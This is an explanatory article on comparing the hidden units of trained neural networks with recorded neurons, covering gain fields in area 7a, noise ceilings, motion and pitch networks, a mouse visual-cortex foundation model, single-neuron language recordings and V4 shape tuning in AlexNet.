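# Comparing hidden units of trained networks with recorded neurons to find interpretable representations

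## What is compared, and what a match could show

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the weights of their connections, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce a single number, its activity. Training gradually changes the weights until the network gives the right output for each input. The hidden units lie between the input and the output. Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit's activity should represent, and examining the weights after training is seldom enough to work it out.

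One way to find out what a hidden unit does is to study it as physiologists study neurons. A physiologist shows an animal a series of stimuli, records how strongly a neuron fires to each, and looks for a simple rule that relates the firing to some property of the stimuli. The same experiment works on a hidden unit. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that networks suit such tools well because their units, like neurons, combine weighted inputs and transform the result, and because an experimenter can observe and alter every unit, which nobody can do with every neuron in a brain. If a unit and a neuron follow the same rule, this may be a clue to what the unit does.

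A *response profile* records how strongly a unit or neuron responds to each stimulus in a set. Plotted against one property of the stimulus, such as the tilt of a bar, the profile becomes a *tuning curve*. If a neuron fires most for vertical bars and less as the bar tilts away, its tuning curve is hump-shaped. A *candidate function* is a simple formula with few parameters that an investigator fits to the profile. A bell curve with a preferred tilt, a width and a height would fit the hump, and its preferred tilt would describe what the neuron responds to. An *intermediate variable* is a quantity that a network computes between input and output and uses to produce the output. For example, a network that predicts whether a thrown ball will clear a fence may compute the ball's speed, even though speed is not part of its output. The method aims to find intermediate variables, but a tuning curve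 is only evidence about them, since a unit can respond to speed without the network using that response.

### Gain fields in area 7a

In 1988, David Zipser and Richard Andersen published the founding example, a network model of area 7a, which is part of the monkey's posterior parietal cortex. Damage to this region leaves people and monkeys unable to reach accurately for things they can see. The region seems to help locate objects as the eyes move. When the eyes turn, the image of a stationary lamp moves across the retina, yet a person can still reach for the lamp. The lamp's position relative to the head is the sum of its position on the retina and the position of the eyes in their sockets. For example, a lamp 10° to the right of the point of gaze, with the eyes turned 20° to the left, is 10° left of straight ahead.

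*The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes how experimenters looked for this sum in single neurons. While a monkey with its head fixed looked straight ahead, they flashed a stimulus at various places to map a neuron's receptive field, the region in which a stimulus changes the neuron's firing. They then repeatedly flashed the stimulus at the spot on the retina that gave the strongest response, while the monkey looked in nine different directions. The firing changed with the direction of gaze, even though the image stayed at the same place on the retina. One neuron fired strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right.

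Such a map of responses across gaze directions is the neuron's *gain field*. Eye position acts like a volume control: it scales the response and leaves the preferred spot on the retina where it was. Andersen and Zipser wrote this as a product,

A = G(eye position) × W(retinal position),

where A is the firing rate, W is the visual response profile (a bell curve in the simplest case) and G is the gain. In many neurons G is *planar*, meaning that a plot of the gain against horizontal and vertical gaze forms a tilted flat sheet. Of the 87 neurons with complete gain fields, 16 showed no effect of gaze on the response to the stimulus. Among the rest, 55% had planar or largely planar gain fields. The share rose to 78% when the count took in all of a neuron's firing, including the background activity that goes on without any stimulus.

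The firing rate of a neuron of this kind is not enough to tell where the lamp is relative to the head, because a middling rate could come from a well-placed stimulus at low gain or a badly placed one at high gain. Andersen and Zipser never found a neuron in area 7a that signalled head-centred position at every gaze direction, and they concluded that the information must be spread across many neurons. They had no explanation for why a brain would use such an odd-looking code.

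### The network and its hidden units

Zipser came upon an account more or less by accident. Zipser later recalled that the task in January 1987 was to train a network to add two vectors. A single layer of units could have approximated the sum accurately, so the network didn't need its hidden layer.

In the version that Andersen and Zipser described, a 10 × 10 grid of input units represented the retina. Each unit was most active for a spot at its own location, with 8° between neighbours. Four more input units gave the position of the eyes, two for the horizontal direction and two for the vertical. In each pair, the activity of one unit rose and that of the other fell as the eyes turned. The hidden layer had nine units in one of the simulations, and two or four output units had to give the head-centred position of the spot. Training began from random weights. The programmers presented pairs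 of retinal and eye positions, compared the output with the correct sum of the two positions, and used backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change to reduce it. After about 1,000 presentations, the typical error was smaller than the spacing of the retinal grid.

The hidden units developed gain fields, although the set-up did not specify them. When the experimenters repeated the monkey experiment on these units, with a probe at each retinal location for each of nine eye positions, the receptive fields stayed fixed on the retina while eye position scaled the response in a roughly planar way.

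The units only add their inputs. The product comes from the S-shaped curve that each unit then applies to its sum. Suppose a stimulus always adds 2 to the sum. If the eye position holds the sum at −4 before the stimulus appears, the stimulus raises activity from 0.02 to 0.12 on the standard S-curve (the logistic function). If the eye position holds it at −2, the same stimulus raises activity from 0.12 to 0.50, almost four times as much. Near the foot of the curve, addition therefore behaves much like multiplication, and background activity rises along with the gain. On the straight middle part, the gain would stay constant, and near the top it would shrink. Andersen and Zipser found several kinds of relation between background and gain in their recordings too.

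Andersen and Zipser called their comparison of receptive fields "qualitative". They sorted the fields of neurons and units into three classes by complexity, from a single smooth peak to several equal peaks, and showed examples side by side. Part of the resemblance did not come from learning, since three of the most complex unit fields shown came from untrained units with random weights, as Zipser (1989) noted in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*.

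The comparison of gain fields was at least quantitative. When all activity was counted, every hidden unit had a planar gain field, compared with 80% of the neurons. When only the response to the stimulus was counted, the result depended on the format of the training target. If the output units' activity rose or fell steadily with position, 78% of the hidden units had gain fields that were planar or at least monotonic (steadily rising or falling). If each output unit instead preferred one particular place, 36% did. The figure for the neurons was 55%, and Andersen and Zipser raised the possibility that the parietal cortex uses both formats. The percentages are consistent with that, but the model's figure changes by 42 points with the target format, so a neuronal figure near the middle of that range is weak evidence of a match. The network also failed to produce the peaked gain fields, highest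 at one gaze direction and lower all around, that they counted in 22% of the recorded cells. They suggested that those cells may have no part in the transformation, which may be right, but it also removes the model's clearest failure from the comparison.

The hidden units resemble one class of neurons in area 7a, and that class makes up about half of the area, according to a grant abstract on the model in the database Grantome. Zipser put it less exactly, in a claim that became attached to this work. He wrote that the hidden units account for about half of the area's neurons "in considerable detail", which is easy to misread as a score. Zipser's 1989 report shows that the class consists of neurons that combine eye position with visual signals. Neurons driven by only one of these had served as the pattern for the network's inputs, so they were not among those the hidden units could match.

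### Why the match does not identify the learning rule

If training by backpropagation produces units that resemble neurons in the brain, the brain may learn by something like backpropagation. Zipser raised this question in 1989 and left it for experiments to settle. There was reason to doubt the idea from the start, because backpropagation needs detailed error signals to travel backwards along the connections, each to a particular unit, and few neuroscientists think that neurons can do this.

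Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1991), in *A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation*, kept the same task but trained the network with a form of reinforcement learning. A companion paper, *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, gives the details. Each hidden and output unit either fires or stays silent at random, with a probability set by its weighted inputs. After each attempt, the whole network receives a single number between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the output was to correct, and no unit receives a separate error of its own. If the number is high, each unit adjusts its weights to make what it just did more likely. If it is low, the unit makes a much smaller adjustment in the opposite direction.

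Learning was noisier than with backpropagation but could reach any accuracy the experimenters wanted, and the network also worked for pairs of eye and retinal positions not used in training. The hidden units again had large, irregular receptive fields and roughly planar gain fields, and they resembled the neurons about as closely as before. Mazzoni and colleagues could move the weights from one kind of network to the other with no appreciable loss of accuracy, although the individual values differed. The findings also held when there was an extra layer of units between the hidden layer and the output.

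When two learning rules both produce planar gain fields, finding those fields in a monkey does not favour either rule. Mazzoni and colleagues attributed the result to the layered structure and training towards a correct answer that the two networks shared. Such training may not be necessary, however. Navarro, Smithson and Stringer (2020), in *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields*, obtained gain fields in a self-organising network, which adjusts its connections without a target output. Their simulations produced both peaked and steadily rising gain fields, and the mixture depended on how broadly the eye-position inputs were tuned. An investigator can learn something from this sort of match about the computation a unit performs, but very little about how the unit came to perform it.

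### Three claims a match may support

People who report a match between units and neurons may be claiming any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the candidate function describes the unit, that the unit and neuron represent the same thing, or that the network uses the variable in question.

The descriptive claim can be tested without recordings from a brain. It holds if the function predicts the unit's responses to stimuli that were not used in the fitting, and does so better than rival functions of similar simplicity. The main danger is that the unit is responding to another variable, which the experiment did not vary separately. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with apples. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response to colour will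 look the same as a response to ripeness, and only apples that stay green when ripe can separate the two. The same problem arose in the area 7a recordings. In a lit room, turning the eyes also moves the image of the room across the retina, so a neuron that seemed to respond to eye position might have been responding to the background. The experimenters therefore made many of the recordings in darkness. For 12 neurons they also used prisms, which made the monkey turn its eyes while the image of the background stayed in the same place on the retina. The effect of eye position remained in 11 of the 12.

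Claiming that a unit and a neuron *represent* the same thing goes further than claiming that one formula fits both. Pohl and colleagues separate several kinds of evidence that neuroscientists offer for representation, and express them with two quantities from information theory: H, the variability of a quantity, and I, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. A response r is *sensitive* to a feature s if I(s;r)/H(s) is high, meaning that the response provides much of the information about the feature. It is *specific* if I(s;r)/H(r) is high, meaning that the feature explains most of the response's variation. It is *invariant* if changes in anything else do not affect it while the feature is held constant. Both ratios and the corresponding measure of invariance range from 0 to 1. The fourth kind of evidence, *functionality*, concerns whether later stages of processing use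 the response.

Gain fields show why these distinctions matter. Let s be head-centred position. A gain-field neuron carries some information about s, so its sensitivity is above zero, but invariance fails because the same head-centred position draws different responses at different gaze directions. The product of gain and retinal profile can therefore describe a unit well even though it would be wrong to say that the unit represents head-centred position. Only the hidden layer as a whole encodes that position, which is the sum of retinal position and gaze direction. A rival account of gain fields, relevant to the choice of candidate function, gives the same neurons a more general role.

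A claim of shared representation also needs a distinctive resemblance, one that exceeds what an untrained network shows and involves a property that is not found everywhere. The area 7a match has become less distinctive over time. *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* lists reports of gain fields across the visual areas of the cortex, including the primary visual cortex, and calls them "perhaps even ubiquitous", so a unit with a gain field resembles neurons in many areas. The network's output units still have few known counterparts. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates*, mapped hundreds of neurons in two other areas involved in eye movements and found only a small fraction with fully head-centred receptive fields. They inferred that the brain must carry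 out the transformation there by other means, such as gain fields. Their finding supports the general idea behind the 1988 model, but it does not show that any unit corresponds to any neuron.

Networks can solve the same task in many ways, so a network and a brain that share a task may not share a solution. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, accept this but argue that a few constraints common to brains and many networks, chiefly non-negative activity and pressure to limit activity and connections, narrow the options enough for the tuning of single cells to reveal the method in use. In their small example, a network must sort four points into two classes that no straight line can separate, but a third coordinate also distinguishes the classes. If the classes are far apart on that coordinate, two hidden units read it off, whereas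 if they are close, four units appear, one for each point. The output is correct in both cases, and the tuning of single units shows which method the network found. Whittington and Dorrell call their broader thesis "a long way from substantiated", above all in vision, where the brain's own method remains unknown. Some recent studies that use unit tuning make weaker claims. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compares networks trained to predict the activity of mouse visual cortex and finds that different architectures develop differently tuned units under the same training objective. It treats the comparison with cortex as a reference range rather than as proof that units and neurons correspond one to one.

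Even a close match between response profiles does not show that a network *uses* a variable, because that is a claim about causes. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* that a response can accompany behaviour without producing it. The stimulus may drive both through separate routes, or the response may come after the behaviour, for example by monitoring it. Intervening on the response can test whether it has a causal role. In a classic experiment on monkeys, electrically stimulating neurons that prefer one direction of motion shifted the animals' reports of what they saw towards that direction. The corresponding test is far easier in a network, where researchers can change a unit's activity or silence the unit (ablation). The test is also needed because strong tuning is a poor guide to importance. Lindsay cites several studies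 of artificial networks in which the sharpness of single-unit tuning mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and in some the relation was negative. In Zipser and Andersen's network, all information passes through the hidden layer, so the layer as a whole must matter, but a unit's gain field does not show how much that unit contributes.

For an investigator who wants to understand the network rather than the brain, the claim that matters is that the network uses what the unit represents. This can be true even if no neuron behaves like the unit. Recorded neurons help earlier in the investigation, by suggesting candidate functions the investigator would not otherwise have considered and by providing an outside check on whether a function describes something real or just happens to fit the data.

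### The procedure in order

1. Choose a brain area with suitable recordings, a set of stimuli, and a network whose task and inputs resemble those of the area.
2. Present the stimuli to the network and store the response profile of every hidden unit.
3. Fit a candidate function to each profile and compare it with rival functions.
4. Repeat the analysis where no real match should exist, such as on shuffled responses, and on an untrained network to see what training adds.
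5. Match the remaining units to individual neurons that follow the same function.
6. Test the matches on cells and stimuli kept out of all the fitting and selection.
7. Alter or silence the matched units and see whether the output changes as the function predicts.

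## Choosing the recordings, the stimuli and the network

A unit and a neuron may respond differently to the same stimuli because they compute different things, but a poor choice of recordings or network can also cause a mismatch. The neuron may come from an unsuitable brain area, its responses may be too noisy to match anything, or the network may have learned from inputs unlike those the animal meets. Poor choices can also produce false matches, for example when a narrow set of stimuli makes two different kinds of cell look alike. An investigator can do little about these problems once fitting has begun.

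### Repeats and the noise ceiling

A neuron rarely fires the same number of spikes (the electrical pulses by which neurons signal) when the same picture is shown twice. A hidden unit in most networks responds identically each time, so nearly all the noise in a comparison comes from the neuron. Experimenters reduce this noise by showing each stimulus several times and averaging the responses. No model can predict the noise that remains, so it limits how well any model can score. This limit, called the *noise ceiling*, depends on how much the neuron's responses vary between repeats.

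*Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* describes a common way to estimate it. The investigator splits the repeats at random into two halves, averages each half, correlates the two averages across stimuli, and does this again for many random splits. Suppose the typical correlation, the split-half reliability, is 0.6. Each half contains only half the repeats, so the average of all of them must be more reliable than that. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the full average:

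2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75.

The stimuli therefore account for 75% of the variance in the averaged responses, and noise accounts for the rest. A perfect model would correlate with those responses at √0.75, or about 0.87. The square root is needed because the model's predictions contain no noise, whereas both halves of the data do. If a model's measured correlation with the neuron is 0.50, the corrected value is 0.50 / 0.87, or about 0.58, and the variance explained rises from 25% to 33%.

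A correct model can look mediocre if its score isn't corrected for trial-to-trial noise. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, simulated an experiment with 362 stimuli, four repeats and an exactly correct model. When the stimuli caused half as much variance as the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5), the uncorrected share of variance explained averaged 0.67. The shortfall differs from neuron to neuron, so a ranking of neurons by uncorrected score partly reflects how noisy they are.

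Corrections can also make the estimate too high. Pospisil and Bair compared the published methods in a simulation where the true share was 0.5, and one that used split halves and the Spearman–Brown formula returned an average of 1.04. The simulation's settings imply a reliability of 0.5, and the uncorrected share was 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.5 gives the correct share, while dividing it by 0.5 squared gives 1, so the method seems to have divided by the reliability twice. The correct divisor is the square root of the reliability for a correlation and the reliability itself for a squared correlation.

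Even the right formula becomes unstable when the reliability is close to zero, because it then divides by a small, uncertain number. A measured correlation of 0.15 becomes 0.49 with a split-half reliability of 0.05 and 0.76 with a reliability of 0.02, although few experiments could tell those two reliabilities apart. If the halves correlate negatively, the formula fails because it requires the square root of a negative number. Using their own estimator, Pospisil and Bair obtained an impossible 1.81 for one neuron in MT, a motion area of the monkey brain. For another they obtained 0.59, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1. The second result is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. It is safer to drop such neurons under a rule fixed in advance than to correct them.

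The recording method strongly affects the noise. Electrodes detect spikes directly, whereas calcium imaging infers activity from a fluorescent signal and can cover far more neurons at once. Pospisil and Bair compared the two methods in the primary visual cortex of mice that saw the same striped patterns. The median signal-to-noise ratio was 0.12 with electrodes and 0.01 with calcium imaging. About 37% of the imaged cells failed a test for reliable tuning to the patterns, even with about 50 repeats of each. An investigator who chose imaging to record tens of thousands of cells might find that no network matches many of them because of noise in the recordings, not because of any flaw in the networks.

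Repeats also use up recording time that could go to new stimuli. In *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024) recorded from the auditory cortex of ferrets. They fitted their models to between 7,000 and 63,000 different snippets of natural sound and tested them on six held-out 18-second sequences, each played 10 to 20 times. This division is also sensible for comparing units with neurons, because noise tends to average out when fitting to thousands of stimuli. A test score, however, is hard to interpret without a noise ceiling, which the repeats are used to estimate.

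### Rat neurons and a network trained on motion

A cell that responds to only a small part of the visual field can detect only the part of an edge's motion at right angles to the edge. The brain has to combine several such signals to recover an object's true direction. Physiologists test whether a cell reflects this combination with plaids, each made of two striped gratings that drift in different directions. A *component cell* responds whenever either grating moves in its preferred direction. If the gratings drift 120° apart, its tuning curve for plaids has two peaks, 60° to either side of the direction it prefers for a single grating. A *pattern cell* responds to the motion of the whole plaid, so its curve has one peak, at the direction it prefers for a single grating.

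Matteucci, Bellacosa Marotti and colleagues (2023), in *Truly pattern*, applied this test to anaesthetised rats. They used each neuron's responses to gratings to predict how an ideal component cell and an ideal pattern cell would respond to plaids. They then correlated each prediction with the neuron's real responses while holding the other prediction constant, and rescaled the results into two scores, Zc (component) and Zp (pattern). They classified a direction-selective neuron as a pattern cell if Zp was significantly above zero and larger than Zc, and as a component cell in the reverse case.

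In the rats, pattern cells made up 6% of the direction-selective neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, and 9% in the neighbouring area LM, but a third area, RL, had only one. An earlier study of mice found many pattern cells in RL and none in V1. The difference may be due to species, but anaesthesia could also contribute. Pattern cells are almost absent from V1 in anaesthetised monkeys, yet one study counted 9% in awake ones. Someone who recorded only from RL in these rats would have concluded that a network's pattern units have almost no counterpart in the rat brain.

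The stimuli could also have caused the opposite error, making other cells look like pattern cells. If a cell has a short, wide receptive field, its two peaks for plaids can be so broad that they merge into one, even though the cell does not combine any motion signals. An earlier study of mouse V1 had found that cells could change from pattern to component behaviour when the angle between the gratings changed, and Matteucci and colleagues used only one angle. To check for this error, they used films of random noise to estimate the linear filter that best described each neuron, then used the filter to predict its responses to gratings and plaids. Judged by these predictions, most of the 58 component cells in this analysis were still component cells, but none of the 17 pattern cells was still a pattern cell. A linear filter therefore does not explain the pattern cells' tuning.

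DorsalNet is a six-layer model of the monkey's dorsal stream, the visual pathway that handles motion. It was trained to work out from video how a virtual agent was moving through a simulated world. Matteucci and colleagues compared it with the rat neurons in two ways.

First they put the units through the same tests as the neurons and found most of the same differences between types. Both types of unit responded less to plaids than to gratings, as in the rat. Linear filters again captured component units better than pattern units. The share of component units fell with depth in the network while the share of pattern units rose, and there were signs of a similar shift from V1 to LM in the rat. Rat pattern cells were slightly less sensitive than component cells to the exact position of the stripes, but in DorsalNet this difference was small and not significant. This comparison did not adjust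 the network to fit the rat data, so the results could have differed.

The second comparison used a linear mapping, which predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of many units' responses. Matteucci and colleagues fitted each neuron using only DorsalNet's component units, and then using only its pattern units. When they classified the responses predicted from component units, about 60% of the component cells kept their original classification, but fewer than 30% of the pattern cells did. With pattern units, almost 70% of the pattern cells kept their classification, while nearly all the component cells became unclassified.

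Much of this result follows from arithmetic. If every unit in a pool responds to plaids exactly as it does to gratings, so does any weighted sum of those units, so the pool cannot produce a component cell. Likewise, a pool of ideal component units cannot produce a pattern cell. The fits do show that each pool covers enough directions, with sharp enough tuning, to reproduce the matching cells, but they add less independent evidence than the contrast suggests. The result for neurons of neither type is more informative. No pool of units predicted these neurons well, including DorsalNet's own unclassified units, and they made up between 67% and 77% of the direction-selective cells in each area, so the network resembles the rat for only a minority of those cells.

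### The training sounds and the simulated ear

Experimenters can retrain a network with a different simulated ear or on different sounds, which they can hardly do with an animal. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) did this for pitch in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*. A voice or violin producing a note at 200 Hz also produces sound at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. These frequencies, including 200 Hz, are the note's harmonics. The lowest is called the fundamental frequency and mostly determines the pitch. People judge pitch precisely when a sound contains low-numbered harmonics, but poorly when it contains only high-numbered ones.

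Saddler and colleagues trained 400 networks of different designs to identify the fundamental frequency of short clips of speech and music in background noise. The input was a detailed simulation of 100 auditory nerve fibres. They then ran the ten most accurate networks through five classic listening experiments, using artificial tones that were not part of the training data. The networks reproduced the main human result in all five, although some effects differed in size. Across all 400 networks, those that did better on the training task also behaved more like people in four of the five experiments.

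Saddler and colleagues next altered the simulated ear and retrained the ten networks. Nerve fibres fire in time with a sound wave up to a certain frequency, which the standard simulation sets at 3,000 Hz. When this limit was lowered to 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz, the networks' pitch judgements became less precise and less like people's. With the lower limits, the judgements also worsened as tones grew louder, which does not happen in people. Raising the limit to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz made little difference. Making the ear's frequency filters twice as broad or twice as narrow also made little difference, although many theories of pitch had given those filters a central role. When the networks instead learned their own filters from raw sound, they became clearly less human-like in two of the five experiments.

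Changing the training sounds had a more striking effect. Speech and music carry more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. Saddler and colleagues kept the normal ear but trained the networks on synthetic tones with the opposite balance. These networks judged pitch well from high-numbered harmonics and poorly from low-numbered ones, and their results correlated with human results at −0.98. Networks trained without background noise did badly once the two lowest harmonics were missing, whereas people still hear the pitch of such sounds. Training on synthetic tones and noise that matched only the average spectra of the natural training sounds, and the way those spectra varied, restored human-like behaviour.

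The reversed networks had the same architecture, task and simulated ear as the human-like ones. Someone who tested only the reversed networks might have concluded that networks and people process pitch by different mechanisms, when the difference came from the training data. The training target can matter as much, as it did in models of grid cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations.

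Besides behaviour, Saddler and colleagues measured tuning curves inside the normally trained networks. Units in the first layer responded to particular frequencies. For example, a unit tuned to 400 Hz responds both to a pure tone at 400 Hz and to a note at 200 Hz, whose second harmonic is 400 Hz. Units in the last layer responded to a particular fundamental frequency, whichever harmonics the sound contained. To measure the change, Saddler and colleagues correlated each unit's tuning curve for pure tones with its curves for several kinds of complex tone. The average correlation rose with depth in all ten networks. The rise disappeared when they shifted the harmonics out of their regular spacing, which also disrupts pitch perception in people and the responses of pitch-tuned neurons in other primates.

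The last layer gives the answer the network was trained to give, so its tuning to the fundamental is unsurprising. A better test is to compare a property that the training labels did not specify. The last layer responded more strongly to sounds with low-numbered harmonics, as did 50 pitch-selective neurons recorded in marmosets and the pitch-sensitive areas found in brain scans of 13 people. This resemblance is between population averages, so it does not match any individual unit to a neuron.

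### Inside a network that predicts mouse visual cortex

A network's task and data are about as close to the recordings as they can be when the network learns to predict the recordings themselves. One example is a foundation model of mouse visual cortex, a large model meant for reuse on new animals and stimuli. It learned to predict the responses of neurons in several mice from the videos the mice watched. After noise correction, its predictions correlate with the real responses at up to about 0.7.

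Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined its internal stages as a physiologist would. The video first passes through an encoder of ten layers, and then through a recurrent stage, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. A readout stage, trained separately for each mouse, then combines the resulting features into a prediction for every neuron. Bertram and colleagues presented drifting gratings and moving dot patterns, and compared the units at each stage with earlier recordings from the mouse retina and V1. They summarised the comparison by averaging four standard measures of similarity:

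| Stage of the network | Similarity to retina | Similarity to V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (six layers tested) | 0.26–0.33 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Recurrent stage | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Output | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The recurrent stage came closest to both the retina and V1, whereas the encoder would resemble the retina most if the stages followed the order of the visual system. The encoder scored poorly because many of its units stayed strongly active throughout every stimulus, whatever its pattern or direction. The retina has no such cells, and in the cortex low selectivity occurs only among inhibitory neurons.

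The readout units also differed from mouse V1 neurons in that they fell into separate clusters, with almost identical responses within each one. In V1, response profiles vary continuously, so a map that places similar neurons close together has no gaps. Weighted sums of the readout units produced an output whose overall map looked much like V1's, although too many of the individual responses were brief bursts at the start of the stimulus. Bertram and colleagues call the network only a "partial digital twin".

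A network can predict neurons well without having brain-like stages inside, because the readout can combine many unrealistic responses into a weighted sum that is close to a realistic one. Bertram and colleagues studied only one model with a limited set of stimuli, so their work shows that good prediction does not guarantee a brain-like interior, but not how often the two occur together. The summary scores can also mislead. On one of the four measures, the first encoder layer scored as highly similar to the brain, probably because repeating stimuli produced repeating activity there, for reasons unrelated to how neurons behave.

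### Single neurons and language

Most networks that people now want to interpret are language models, and there are few recordings to compare them with. Only humans use language in the relevant sense, and surgeons place electrodes in human brains only for medical reasons. *Linguistics and human brain*, a review of computational work on language, describes single-neuron recordings as still rare and limited in the brain areas they cover.

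The most detailed set comes from Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*. They recorded 287 neurons in one region of the left prefrontal cortex, in 13 patients who were awake during surgery to implant brain stimulators. Each patient heard an average of 459 different words, presented in sentences. The researchers sorted the words into nine groups, such as food, animals and actions, using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers based on which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Forty-eight of the neurons responded selectively to at least one group. A decoder using the combined activity of these neurons could identify the group of a new word 36% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

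These neurons could suggest a function for a unit in a language model, such as a preference for words about food. Testing the match in detail is harder because the vocabulary has only about 50 words per group, too few to distinguish a unit that responds to food from one that responds mainly to fruit or to meals. The groups also come from statistics of text, which language models learn too, so a model may share the groups with the neurons without sharing anything more specific.

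The noise ceiling also can't be estimated in the ordinary way, from repeated responses to the same stimulus. A patient heard each word just over twice on average, usually in different sentences, and a neuron's response to a word depends on the sentence. When Jamali and colleagues played the words in random order to test nine neurons, their selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to a single group of words. Repeating whole passages doesn't solve the problem, because a listener follows a story differently the second time. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* therefore estimates the ceiling from how well one person's brain activity tracks the average of a group who heard the same story. This method works for brain regions because they can be matched across people, but a neuron recorded in one patient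 has no known counterpart in another.

The choice of brain area may also determine whether a unit matches a neuron. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* describes recordings from the hippocampus and amygdala, deeper structures involved in memory and emotion, while patients learned two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97% did so regardless of the story. The task differed from that of Jamali and colleagues, so the area may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, a language-model unit whose response depends on the surrounding sentence might match a prefrontal neuron but not one in the hippocampus. Larger samples exist for these deeper areas. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* draws on 1,415 neurons from patients who learned a story, but the story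 involved only a few specific concepts, so the data cover little of the wide range of words a language model handles.

Most comparisons with language models use coarser signals than single-neuron recordings. The *“Podcast” ECoG dataset* contains recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine people who listened to a 30-minute story of more than 5,000 words. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Such data can show which layer of a model best predicts activity in a brain region, and when, but they cannot be used to match a hidden unit to a single neuron.

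## Fitting a response profile to every unit

An investigator can now show the stimuli to every unit and fit a candidate function to each response profile. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, did this with AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet greatly improved on earlier image recognition in 2012, and far more capable networks have long since replaced it. The study is still a good worked example because it used the same shapes and formula for units and neurons, and because one of the best-fitted units turned out to be doing something other than what the fit suggested.

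The neurons came from V4, a middle stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. Neurons in V1, near the start of the pathway, respond to small edges at particular angles, and some neurons near the end respond to whole categories such as faces. Physiologists still disagree about what the neurons in between represent.

### The shapes, the neurons and the units

Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, designed the stimuli by joining sharp points, bulges and hollows into closed outlines in systematic combinations. The set used for AlexNet had 51 shapes, each at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images. A circle needs only one image because it looks the same at every rotation. Many otherwise different shapes share a boundary element, such as a sharp point at the top. If a neuron responds to all the shapes with that element and to few others, the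 element describes its preference better than any whole shape does.

Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 neurons in two monkeys and chose 222 that responded to curves, angles or similar figures in preliminary tests. They often skipped cells that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar. The final data came from the 109 neurons they tested with the complete stimulus set at least three times. Because of this selection, these cells were more likely to fit a shape formula than V4 neurons in general.

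AlexNet has more than 1.5 million units in eight layers. The first five layers, Conv1 to Conv5, are convolutional. Each repeats the same sets of weights across the image, so most of the network's units are copies of one another that respond to different places. The last three layers, FC6 to FC8, are fully connected, so each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Pospisil and colleagues kept only the central copy of each convolutional unit, which left 22,096 units. These have only 10,568 distinct sets of weights. Each set appears two to four times because Pospisil and colleagues counted the steps within a layer separately (for example, before and after the network sets negative values to zero).

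The shapes were white on black, and the largest was 32 pixels across in an image 227 pixels wide. Each unit in Conv1 covers an area only 11 pixels across, too small for that shape, so the main comparison starts at Conv2. AlexNet had been trained on photographs and not on shapes like these, so the first check was whether they affected its units at all. In the convolutional layers, the shapes produced about as wide a range of responses as photographs did. From FC6 onwards, the range was a third to a half as wide as for photographs.

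Some units responded too rarely to analyse. Across the network, 13% gave no response to any shape and 7% responded to just one image. A single response cannot establish a preference for a kind of curve, so the fits to such units were meaningless. Pospisil and colleagues measured how sparse each unit's responses were by *kurtosis*, which is high when a few responses are much larger than the rest. They kept only units within the range they found in V4, from 2.9 to 42. A unit that responded to only one of the 362 images would have a kurtosis of about 360.

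### The angular position and curvature function

The candidate function, also from Pasupathy and Connor, treats a shape as a list of boundary elements, each with two numbers. The first is its curvature, on a scale from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp point. The second is its angular position, the direction in which it lies from the centre of the shape, with 0° to the right and 90° at the top. The predicted response to a shape is

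R = k × max over j of [ exp(−(cⱼ − μc)² / 2σc²) × exp(−(aⱼ − μa)² / 2σa²) ],

where cⱼ and aⱼ are the curvature and angular position of element j. The two exponentials are bell curves (Gaussians) that equal 1 when the element matches the preference exactly and fall towards 0 as it departs from it. The function has five parameters:

- μc is the preferred curvature and σc the tolerance around it.
- μa is the preferred angular position and σa the tolerance around it.
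- k is the size of the response to a perfect element.

The function multiplies the two bell curves for each element and keeps only the largest product, so a second well-placed point would not raise the prediction and a poorly matched element elsewhere on the outline would not lower it.

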